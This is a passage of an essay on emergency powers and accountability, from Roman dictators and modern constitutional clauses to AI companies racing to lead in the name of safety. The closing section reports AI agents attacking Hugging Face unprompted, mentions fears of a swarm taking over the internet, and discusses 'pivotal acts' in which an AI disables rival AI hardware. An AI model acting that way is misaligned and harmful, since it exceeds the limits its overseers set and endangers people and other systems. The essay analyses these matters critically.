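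Three rules made the Roman dictatorship less dangerous than it sounds. A consul named the dictator, normally on the Senate's advice, and normally chose someone other than himself, so the man who declared the emergency did not usually receive the power. The dictator was given a particular task, such as fighting a war, putting down unrest or holding an election. He served for at most six months and was expected to resign sooner if he finished the task. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BCE, defeated the enemy, and resigned after about two weeks.

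Each rule makes a false security argument harder to sustain. A man who wants to be dictator can't declare that Rome is in danger and appoint himself. A stated task lets everyone see when he has finished it, and a fixed term ends his power without anyone having to persuade him to leave. The Harts appointed themselves, described their task as keeping people safe, which has no end, and set no date for giving up power.

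For three centuries the Roman dictatorship worked as intended. Van den Berge dates the first dictator to 501 BCE and counts 87 more dictatorships by 202 BCE, when Rome defeated Carthage. Twelve of them came while Hannibal's army was in Italy. The early records mix history with legend, and Livy, the main source, wanted to give readers examples of good and bad character, so the stories of modest dictators may be idealized. Still, none of these men seems to have made himself a tyrant.

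Historians disagree about what restrained Roman dictators. Van den Berge, who follows the Dutch legal historian Marc de Wilde, argues that the restraints were mostly informal. Others think the law bound the dictator too. The New Rambler's *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law* reviews a book in which Benjamin Straumann places the emergency dictatorship under a higher, constitutional law. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* calls the dictatorship "widely cited but ill understood" and argues that laws are only one of several constraints on power in an emergency. On any of these views, the dictator needed other people's cooperation and would soon be a private citizen among men he had commanded.

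The people could sometimes intervene as well. In 217 BCE Fabius Maximus refused to fight Hannibal in open battle and wore him down instead. The Romans grew impatient and voted to give his deputy, Minucius, equal command. In Livy's account, Minucius soon led his men into a trap and Fabius had to rescue him. The Romans had exercised control over their protector and had apparently been wrong, as will sometimes happen with any real check on power.

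But the arrangement fell short of Pettit's standard. The dictators came from the same small elite as the consuls who named them. Livy writes that the first dictator's appointment terrified the common people, who could no longer appeal against his sentences. A rule that somebody else must choose the keeper gives the farmers little protection if only the Harts' cousins may choose.

After 202 BCE, Rome appointed no dictators for 120 years. Its wars had moved overseas, where governors already had nearly unchecked power. Then in 82 BCE the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla, who had captured the city with his army, had himself made dictator with no time limit and had hundreds of his enemies killed. He later resigned. Julius Caesar held the office four times, for eleven days, a year, ten years, and finally for life. Machiavelli argued in his *Discourses on Livy* that the office was not to blame, because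 Caesar's soldiers made him a tyrant and would have found him another title. He is probably right, which means the old rules worked only while no Roman general had an army that would fight Rome for him.

Machiavelli also argued that a republic needs emergency rules, because without them it must either keep its ordinary laws and perish or break them to survive. He thought that once people have broken the law for a good purpose, others will break it for a bad one.

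### Modern emergency clauses

Most modern constitutions have rules on emergency power, but many drop the Roman separation between the person who declares an emergency and the person who gains power from it. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino 2004) compares the Roman model with its modern versions and with a newer practice in which parliaments pass ordinary laws that give the government temporary extra powers. The newer practice leaves the legislature in charge, but laws passed in a crisis can easily become permanent.

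| | Who declares the emergency | Who gains power | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Republic | A consul, usually on the Senate's advice | The dictator | The end of the task, or six months |
| Germany, 1919 | The president | The president | A demand from parliament, which the president could dissolve |
| France, 1958 | The president, after consulting others | The president | The president's decision |
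| South Africa, 1996 | The president, under an act of parliament | The government | 21 days, unless parliament extends it |
| South Korea, 1987 | The president | The president | A demand from a majority of parliament |

The German clause failed in July 1930. Parliament rejected the government's budget, President Hindenburg imposed it by emergency decree, and parliament used its right to cancel the decree. Hindenburg dissolved parliament the same day and then issued a new decree. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

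In France, President de Gaulle took emergency powers on 23 April 1961, after a group of generals seized Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. He was not a tyrant and gave them up voluntarily, but Pettit objects to people having to depend on a ruler's goodwill in this way. Under a 2008 reform, the Constitutional Council must examine after sixty days whether the conditions for such powers still exist, and publish its opinion.

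South Africa makes a state of emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts. A simple majority of the National Assembly can extend it once, for up to three months, but each later extension needs 60 per cent. In 2004 the American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a steeper version, in which the required majority rises to 80 per cent. Under such a rule a government with a slim majority can respond to an attack, but it soon needs the consent of the opposition, who gain nothing from the government's power and so have to believe in the threat too.

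### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney tested whether democracies decline more often under a state of emergency. They used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and a statistical model that controlled for other differences. They found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than at other times. This increase is relative, so if a democracy normally had a 4 per cent chance of eroding in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 7 per cent, and most democracies would still not erode that year.

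The finding may not mean that emergencies cause the decline, because a leader who already plans to weaken democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of leaders have such plans, and that democracy has a 30 per cent chance of eroding each year under them and a 2 per cent chance under the rest. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the leaders with such plans declare an emergency, that 20 per cent of the others do, and that emergencies have no effect on democracy. Democracy will still erode in 7.1 per cent of the years with an emergency and 4.2 per cent of those without, which makes erosion about 70 per cent more common in emergency years. A war or an economic collapse could also cause both the emergency and the decline.

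A statistical model can adjust for wars and recessions, which researchers can measure, but hardly for a leader's secret plans. Researchers could look only at emergencies that follow earthquakes and floods, since leaders don't choose when those happen, although they still choose how to respond. The cause matters less to citizens deciding how closely to watch their government, because a state of emergency is a warning sign whether it corrupts leaders or tends to be declared by those who are already corrupt. It matters more to people writing a constitution, because a ban on states of emergency would achieve little if leaders with secret plans would find another method.

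The pandemic gave researchers many emergencies with the same cause. *The Bound Executive* (2021) found that checks and balances survived in many countries, contrary to the common belief that they disappear in a crisis because only the executive has the information and speed to respond. Courts struck down some measures, legislatures amended or ended others, and regional governments set their own policies. These cases show that governments can act in an emergency while other institutions still have power over them, but not that the checks improved the response to the virus.

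### Answering for preventive force

States that use force abroad face much weaker checks. In 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed additional checks in *The Preventive Use of Force*. Luban wanted a rule against nearly all preventive war that same year. Buchanan and Keohane thought that preventive force could sometimes be right to protect basic human rights, but that no state should be the only judge of its own case.

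Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, a state that wants to use preventive force must first present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to a later review. After the fighting, an impartial commission with free access to the country compares what it finds with what the state claimed. If the claims were false or the force was excessive, the state faces penalties, such as paying compensation or bearing more of the cost of rebuilding. Because a veto could block a justified action, Buchanan and Keohane also considered letting a state take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would hold it to the same rules.

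The penalties are meant to make states honest before they act. Suppose a state that wants dominance gains 10 from an invasion whether or not the threat is real, but loses 30 if the commission finds that it was not. If the state thinks the threat is 50 per cent likely to be real, it expects a net loss of 5 from invading, so it does not invade. A frightened state facing the same odds and penalty, which gains 40 by removing a real threat and nothing otherwise, expects a net gain of 5, so it still invades. If it thought the threat only 20 per cent likely to be real, it would expect a net loss of 16 and would do better to look for more evidence. The scheme therefore restrains honest but careless states as well as greedy ones. It would not stop a greedy state that used a real threat as a pretext, unless the commission also asked whether the force was necessary.

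Parts of this happened over Iraq. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented evidence to the Security Council in February 2003, and inspectors in Iraq were able to question some of it. But the invaders had not agreed to accept the Council's judgement. The Iraq Survey Group, which later disproved the claims, worked for the invaders, and no commission could make either government compensate anybody.

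The scheme's obvious weakness is enforcement. A state strong enough to invade others over their objections can usually refuse to pay a fine. It could deposit the money beforehand, but only a state that wanted to be trusted would agree to that. The scheme is therefore more useful for testing a state's motives than for restraining it, as is the offer of an outside veto.

### Too slow, too secret, too easy to rewrite

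Powerful actors often say they don't have time for checks, and sometimes they are right. A town under attack should not hold a meeting before defending itself. But a check can also come after the action. Ackerman would let a government act alone for a week or two before it needed a vote. The people can decide before an emergency what the government may do in that period, and their prior consent matters most for steps that nobody can undo.

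Legislatures can also act quickly to end emergency rule. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, claiming that he had to protect the country from "anti-state forces". Soldiers went to the National Assembly, where staff barricaded the doors and members climbed over fences to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, and only just before the soldiers could stop them, the members voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon complied before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

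Secrecy is a harder problem, because an actor may be unable to show its evidence without helping the enemy. The usual solution is to show it to a few trusted outsiders, which works only if they are independent and actually examine it. Before the Senate voted on Iraq in October 2002, every senator could read the full intelligence estimate, including the dissents about aluminium tubes. *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six had read beyond the summary. The American court that approves secret surveillance turned down only about a dozen of some 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Officials often revised weak applications first, so the judges were not necessarily careless, but they normally heard only the government's side.

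A better arrangement would assign someone with full access to the evidence to argue against the claim. The outsiders can also publish their conclusion without the evidence, and the government can release the evidence once it is no longer dangerous. An official who knows that people will read his words in ten years has some reason to be careful now. These measures don't give the public control in Pettit's sense, but they make the public less dependent on one person's word.

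The last objection is that whoever has emergency power can use it to change the rules. In May 2022 Hungary's governing party used its two-thirds majority to amend the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify an emergency, and the government declared one at once. A check may also weaken by accident. In 1976 the US Congress gave itself the right to end any national emergency by a vote of both houses. After a 1983 Supreme Court decision on a different law, Congress had to let the president veto such a vote. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

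Pettit would let people amend the basic rules, but only by a procedure that no faction controls, such as a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. An emergency government should not be able to start that procedure, much as Machiavelli said that a true dictator could not take authority away from the Senate or the people. But a ruler can ignore this restriction, as Caesar ignored several rules. Pettit himself says that law is not enough unless ordinary people are brave enough to insist on it. They also need the means to insist, so a community should settle who shares control of its weapons before it gathers them in one place.

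## Responsibility after justified control

Suppose the Harts were right that the clans were planning a massacre, that only the barn could stop it, and that no other family could have guarded the barn. But one family lived by hunting and went hungry that winter without its rifles. Most people would say that the Harts owe that family something, even if they ought to do the same again. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, argued that someone can act rightly and still have a good deal to answer for. This is puzzling because a right act seems to leave nothing to answer for.

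### Right and still guilty

Walzer imagines a politician who wins an election by promising to end a colonial war. He goes to the colony's capital to negotiate, where a terrorist campaign is under way. A captured rebel leader knows, or probably knows, where his comrades have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and the bombs will go off within 24 hours. The politician believes that torture is always wrong and said so throughout his election campaign, but he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings.

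Walzer thinks the politician may have done exactly the right thing and has also committed a moral crime. He calls this having dirty hands, a phrase he takes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. Walzer thinks the politician can show that he is still a good man only by admitting his guilt and bearing it, not just by feeling sad. Saint Augustine described a soldier who grieves over killing in a just war, but Augustine did not think such killing was wrong, whereas the politician does think torture is wrong.

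Some philosophers hold that torture is wrong whatever the consequences, so he should have refused. Others distrust the example. Henry Shue once allowed that torture might be permissible in extreme cases, but he later called such hypothetical cases a "dreamland" that distracts us from judging real ones.

Many consequentialists reply that if torture was the best choice, the politician has nothing to feel guilty about. They may see moral rules as summaries of what has usually worked, so breaking one for a good reason isn't wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought guilt could still be useful because people who feel bad about breaking rules break them less often. Since most people calculate consequences badly, it is usually better that they follow the rules. Walzer answers that nobody can feel guilty just because guilt is useful. The more firmly someone believes they did nothing wrong, the less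 guilt they will feel, and the less it will restrain them next time.

Walzer also describes a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he is an executioner. If the execution is right, we should be glad when this trick eases a soldier's mind. But suppose a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part anyway, for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, he did not take the prisoner's innocence very seriously.

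The philosopher Kai Nielsen thought the idea of dirty hands was confused, since an act cannot be both wrong and not wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he held that an official with only bad options should choose the lesser evil, and that an official who feels guilty afterwards need not be guilty. Michael Stocker replies that dirty hands have the same structure as many ordinary moral conflicts, in which a duty still matters even when we should not act on it. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend to drive an injured stranger to hospital has done right, but still owes the friend an explanation. Stephen de Wijze, quoted in Tillyris's *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, similarly denies that moral conflicts are mathematical puzzles with a solution "without remainder".

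In "Moral Luck" (1976), Bernard Williams describes agent-regret, a feeling between guilt and a bystander's sorrow. He imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Any witness would be sorry, but the driver will feel worse because he did it, and he may want to make amends. His friends will tell him that he was not to blame, yet they would think less of him if he agreed too quickly. The example suggests that people can have a reason to do something for those they have harmed, even when they were not at fault. It doesn't prove Walzer right, because the driver is innocent.

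The law sometimes takes a similar view. In 1905 a storm caught a steamship at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, which saved the ship but damaged the dock. The state's supreme court held in 1910 that the crew had acted prudently but that the shipowner still had to pay the dock's owners $500. Robert Nozick suggested in 1968 that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a "duty to make reparations". The Harts can accept such a duty towards the hunters without first deciding whether they are guilty.

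### Who makes the official pay?

Walzer compares three writers on what should happen to people with dirty hands. Machiavelli taught rulers "how not to be good" and promised them glory if they succeeded. But he named no penalty for cruelty and did not say whether his prince is ever troubled by what he has done.

Max Weber's responsible politician suffers over what he does, but Walzer objects that he "himself fixes the price he pays". He lies, sends others to their deaths, and tells us, correctly, that we cannot know how much he suffers for it. Walzer suspects some of these politicians of hypocrisy.

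Walzer prefers Albert Camus, whose play *The Just Assassins* is about Russian revolutionaries who kill a grand duke and accept that they must die for it. Walzer finds this extreme, but he likes the idea that a crime has a definite penalty that other people can impose and that comes to an end. Ideally, we would honour the politician for the good he did and punish him for the wrong. But Walzer concedes that nobody has the authority to do this, and that few politicians with dirty hands face punishment.

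Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels argue that a leader should not be punished at all for justifiably using emergency powers, since he did what he had to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if all the citizens share his guilt, it would be hypocritical for them to shame him alone. These are strong objections to imprisoning or disgracing him, but not to holding an inquiry or taking back his emergency powers, which he has no right to keep anyway.

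### Supreme emergency

In 1973 Walzer allowed dirty hands for fairly ordinary reasons, as in his other example, where a candidate promises school building contracts to a dishonest party boss in return for help in an important election. Four years later, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, he set a much higher standard for killing innocent people. A country may do so only in a "supreme emergency", when a danger is imminent and extreme, such as the enslavement or massacre of a whole people, and there is no other way to avert it.

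Walzer thinks Britain faced such an emergency after Germany defeated France in June 1940. Britain could attack Germany only with bombers, which at night could seldom hit anything smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that, of the planes that attacked their targets, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of the target. From November 1940 the air force told crews to aim at the centres of cities. Walzer accepts this decision, with great reluctance, because a Nazi victory seemed close and nobody could see another way to prevent it.

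By the summer of 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting Germany too, and Churchill said this had opened other possibilities. But the bombing of German cities increased. It killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and most of those civilians died after the emergency was over. The attack on Dresden in February 1945, when Germany had almost lost, killed about 25,000 people. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, argued that bombing cities would end the war sooner and save lives. Historians disagree about whether it did. Walzer replies that even if Harris was right, Britain was no longer trying to escape a catastrophe, so it had no right to kill civilians deliberately.

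The emergency may have been even shorter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands* point out that British pilots had won the Battle of Britain before the November order, making a German invasion unlikely. Walzer could answer that he was also thinking of a Nazi triumph over the rest of Europe.

A harder problem is who else may use the exception. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether our enemies could claim it too. Walzer was at first much less willing to accept this plea from terrorists than from states, although a people without a state can also face massacre. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer, arguing that the exception is narrow and consistent with the rest of his thought. It has to be narrow because frightened people on every side will think it applies to them.

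Walzer insists that an emergency overrides people's rights without cancelling them. So the actor must stop when the danger passes or a less harmful way to meet it appears, and its victims do not need a new argument for why it should. Likewise, the Harts' good reasons for taking the guns in autumn do not entitle them to keep the guns in spring.

### What the actor still owes

If the townspeople kept their rights while the Harts overrode those rights, the townspeople now have claims against the Harts. They cannot press these claims unless they know what the Harts did and why, so the Harts owe them an account. The British government told the public throughout the war that its bombers were attacking military targets, and surveys in 1944 found that most people still believed this, so they could hardly judge a policy they did not know existed. Some facts may have to stay secret for a while, but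 the Harts could publish a list of the rifles on the day they collected them.

The Harts also owe compensation to the hunters. But the whole town is safer because of the barn, so it seems unfair to make the Harts pay all of it, and a family that expected to pay the full amount might let the next massacre happen. De Wijze argues that all the citizens of a democracy, including those who opposed the decision, should help compensate the victims, perhaps through higher taxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this plausible but denies that it makes the opponents guilty.

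Whoever holds the power must also give it back. Returning it all at once may be dangerous, as Pericles said of the Athenian empire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a leader who inherits an unjust war and cannot safely end it overnight. He may have to continue it for a time, but only as part of a plan to get out, and he should change the policies and alliances that led to it. A leader who makes no such effort cannot credibly claim necessity. For the Harts, this would mean helping to settle the feud and starting work on the armoury with three locks.

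Finally, the Harts must let someone else judge what they did. They acted on an estimate that may have been wrong even if everything turned out well, and so far only they have judged it. Abraham Lincoln met part of this obligation. In April 1861, with Congress away and Washington in danger, he let the army detain people without a court hearing along the railway to the capital. In July he defended this to Congress, which authorised such detentions in 1863. But he had meanwhile ignored the chief justice's ruling that the president had no such power, and Congress was more likely to agree with him.

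### "Hard choices"

Leaders who have harmed people often say that they had to make hard choices. This may be true, but it draws attention to the leaders' burden and away from the people they harmed. If they also disclose nothing, compensate nobody, keep their power and answer to no one, they have done nothing about the harm except talk about their own burden. The phrase is then a rationalisation, because it makes keeping power look like another sacrifice.

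On 4 August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his parliament that German troops had entered neutral Belgium. He admitted that this was wrong and broke international law, but he pleaded necessity and promised to make good the wrong once Germany had achieved its military aims. Five weeks later, a memorandum of war aims from his office proposed turning Belgium into a vassal state, though historians dispute how committed he was to it. Germany occupied most of the country for four years and deported about 120,000 Belgians for forced labour.

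Walzer doubts that the invasion was necessary, because Germany could have defended itself in other ways and was hoping for a quick victory. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gives a reason to ask about such alternatives whenever an official claims to have had no choice. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that the claim usually means only that the official did not choose the range of options. The official still chose among them, like a captain who throws his cargo overboard to save the ship.

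### Many hands

When thousands of people plan, build and run a system of control, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that assigning all the responsibility to the person at the top, or to everyone together, distorts it. If we blame only the organisation, either all its members are equally to blame or none of them is.

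Thompson asks instead whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause the result, and whether that person acted from ignorance or under compulsion. Neither excuse always works. Managers may not have known which subordinate would cut corners, but if they rewarded speed, they should have expected that someone would.

People who build weapons or surveillance systems often say that if they hadn't done it, someone else would have. Thompson replies that if this excused one of them, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been ready to do the same. Williams's chemist George could still take the weapons job to keep out someone more enthusiastic, but he would be responsible for the weapons he made.

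According to a review of his book *Restoring Responsibility* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson gives most of the responsibility to those who design an institution, and judges junior officials by what an average official could have accomplished in their place. A carpenter who thought he was building the Harts a hay barn bears no responsibility. If he knew about the guns and fitted one lock when he could have insisted on three, he shares responsibility for the town's dependence on the Harts, though much less than they do.

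Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that leaders who announce that they take full responsibility usually suffer few consequences, and that the announcement often ends the search for anyone else responsible. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deciding not to assign individual blame. It wrote of a "failure of imagination", which gave reformers little idea whose job to change. Thompson wants independent investigators to establish who did what, and named overseers to watch for the same faults in future. The overseers need to know the organisation well, but the people who know it best tend to be friendly towards it.

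### Resignation and dissent

Walzer thinks we probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things. Someone who resigns from such a position uses that right late. He stops adding to the harm, even if a replacement continues the work, but he remains responsible for what he has already built.

The colleagues of someone who resigns may also learn nothing from his departure. When Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project, he agreed to say that he was going for personal reasons. He did more about his share in the bomb afterwards, by campaigning against nuclear weapons for decades. Robin Cook, by contrast, resigned from the British cabinet three days before the invasion of Iraq and explained his reasons to Parliament. The next day 139 members of his party voted that the case for war was unproven. They lost, but Cook had given them an argument as well as the example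 of his resignation. Staff who have resigned from AI companies over safety have also had to decide how much to say.

Other people object and stay. This can be better, since an organisation that loses everyone with scruples will probably behave worse. Williams argued in 1978 that only politicians who are reluctant to do disagreeable things when they are necessary have much chance of avoiding them when they are unnecessary. But a guard who tells the Harts every evening that the barn needs three locks, and then locks it with one, is still guarding it for them despite his objection. He would do well to decide in advance what would make him leave, because he may get used to the job. Whether he stays or leaves, he knows whose rifles are in the barn and who has opened it, and he owes the town that evidence when it asks.

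## AI developers that seek the lead in the name of safety

Several AI companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models of their time, even though their founders have warned that this technology could kill huge numbers of people or help someone seize power over everyone else. Like a guard who stays at his post because a worse guard might take his place, they justify their existence by the belief that less careful people would otherwise build the technology first.

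### The case for a careful leader

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He wants to show that a company can be careful and still succeed, so that AI companies compete to be safe.

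Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A company that finds safer methods can publish them, he argues, and one with a good reputation attracts talented people, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies soon take more interest in those practices. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

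None of this has to give a company power over anyone. A better model gives its maker more power to act, as a good harvest would give the Harts. But a large enough lead would be a decisive strategic advantage, one that lets its holder overpower all rivals. Amodei warns in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader might get so far ahead that the others could hardly catch up. If so, a company that only wanted to be careful could end up with power over everyone.

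### "Someone worse will do it"

Thompson objected that this argument would excuse every weapons-builder who made it. A consequentialist can still ask whether a careful company lowers the risk by joining in. As an invented example, suppose one careless company is going to build powerful AI, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a careful company joins, it has a 50 per cent chance of building the AI first, and its AI would carry only a 10 per cent risk. The overall risk then falls to 15 per cent, provided that joining does not change how the careless company behaves.

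| What the careful company does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 20% |
| Joins, and its rival carries on as before | 15% |
| Joins, and its example cuts the rival's risk to 16% | 13% |
| Joins, and competition makes both hurry, which raises both risks by half | 22.5% |
| Joins, with both effects | 19.5% |

With both effects, joining barely helps. And if an equally careful company would have joined anyway, this one adds nothing except perhaps more hurry.

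The argument therefore works best for a company that has a lot of influence over how safely others build AI and little over how fast. People who use it often say that AI is coming whatever they do, which implies that they have little influence, and also that the world needs them, which implies that they have a lot. Both claims could be true, since a company might change its rivals' safety practices without changing how fast they work. But the talent and money that give a company its influence also drive the competition. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

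Any competitor can make the same argument, because it only has to believe that it is more careful than some rival. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly to keep Google from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) alone. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Musk started xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative. A year later Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, started Safe Superintelligence. Each may have been right about the company he distrusted, but each added a competitor. The unilateralist's curse also implies that the people who go ahead are likely to include those who most overestimate how careful they are.

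In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years on the early training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Sharma and Monalisa report in *The Indian Express* that he said neither company was acting responsibly and accused the industry of "gambling with our ...". Some researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his concern. The columnists observe that a company may see the danger of going too fast and still conclude that it can't slow down because a competitor won't. Each company can then consider itself responsible even though the race as a whole is irresponsible.

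Coxon's charge is hard to dismiss because he had seen two of the leading companies from the inside. But it does not settle whether the race would be safer without Anthropic, because one company could be restraining the other even if both were reckless.

### OpenAI and the fear of a dictator

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A lawsuit that Musk later brought made this and other early emails public.

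OpenAI began as a non-profit. By 2017 it needed far more money than its donors were giving, and the founders discussed adding a for-profit company, which Musk wanted to control, at least at first. That September Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk was afraid that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, would create one. They shared his fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. He had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they pointed out how much absolute control had mattered to him in the negotiations. They also told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed.

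Pettit would recognise the complaint about Musk, because it concerned what Musk would be able to do, whatever he intended. The complaint about Altman resembles the doubt about Rotblat's colleagues, who kept building the bomb even as their reasons for building it changed. The founders had so far directed this kind of suspicion mainly at Google, but Sutskever and Brockman were now applying it to their allies.

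OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. Anyone who sincerely wants a careful company to lead should be willing to promise this, since it makes no difference to humanity which careful company wins. But the promise lets OpenAI decide for itself whether a rival's values are good enough.

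Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He sought $150 billion for a charitable trust and asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an advisory jury of nine found that he had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

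The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had already achieved more. In 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped a plan to end the non-profit's control of the business.

### Pivotal acts

Some people who worry about AI have argued for putting one careful developer in charge of everyone, if only for a day. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a "pivotal act", in which someone uses a powerful AI to change the world so much that the danger is over. In "AGI Ruin" (2022) he argued that whoever first had such an AI under control would need to stop everyone else from building an uncontrolled one soon afterwards. His example, which he offered only to show how drastic the act would have to be, was an AI that destroys the specialised chips on which other AIs run. Like Bertrand Russell in 1947, he had in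 mind a temporary monopoly used to prevent something worse. In 2008 he had warned against trusting one's own reasons for taking power.

In April 2022, shortly before "AGI Ruin" appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in "'Pivotal Act' Intentions" that merely planning such an act does harm. A company that intends to shut down its rivals by force will find it hard to win outsiders' trust, and its own staff may fight over who will control the AI. Critch also thinks the planners are wrong to assume they must act alone. A developer with a very powerful AI could show others what it can do, which might persuade governments to regulate all developers.

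The security dilemma strengthens Critch's first objection, because rivals who expect someone to disable their computers have good reason to hurry, hide their work or strike first. Critch's second objection is less certain, since governments might take years to agree while the danger might arrive in months. But a developer can find out whether governments would agree in time only by asking them, and it should ask before it is powerful enough to ignore their answer.

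The leading companies do not say they plan a pivotal act. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Still, a company with a large enough lead could carry out a pivotal act even if it had not planned one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to hold back models whose dangers exceeded its safeguards. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had already abandoned one part of the policy. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of precautions by the time a model needed the third, but it released such a model without defining the fourth level in the detail it had promised. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old rule, and that its policy specified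 which capabilities would require the fourth level.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy defends this with a version of the replacement argument: if careful developers stop while others go on, the least careful will set the pace. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives a practical reason for keeping such policies flexible. With a fixed list of requirements, a company can spend nearly all its effort on the ones that turn out to matter little, and miss some of the biggest risks.

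These are reasonable grounds for revising a rule. But the pledge was good evidence of Anthropic's motives only because keeping it would have required a sacrifice, and the company withdrew it as powerful AI came closer. Both an honest company and one that never meant to keep its word might have done the same. If two developers are level and both follow the new rule, neither will pause. The rule also gives each developer a safety reason to get ahead, since only a leader can pause without falling behind.

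Later in the year, Anthropic did slow down somewhat. Amodei wrote in September that two developments had changed his mind about the pace. AI was speeding up the creation of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

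In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, a delay that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

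The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate today's from far more dangerous ones. Waits of 14 days would then add up to 12 weeks, while the waits Amodei wants from Congress would add up to 12 to 18 months.

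Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and that the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic's shares had started trading eleven days before the announcement and rose about 7 per cent on the day it was made, though index funds were also buying. However, Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is probably real, but a company seeking dominance could also have accepted one this short, so it is weak evidence of motive.

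Anthropic's decision to hold back a model called Mythos is somewhat better evidence. Amodei says that the company probably gave up a good part of a lead of several months by holding it back from February to June. But a developer can still use a model that it keeps from customers.
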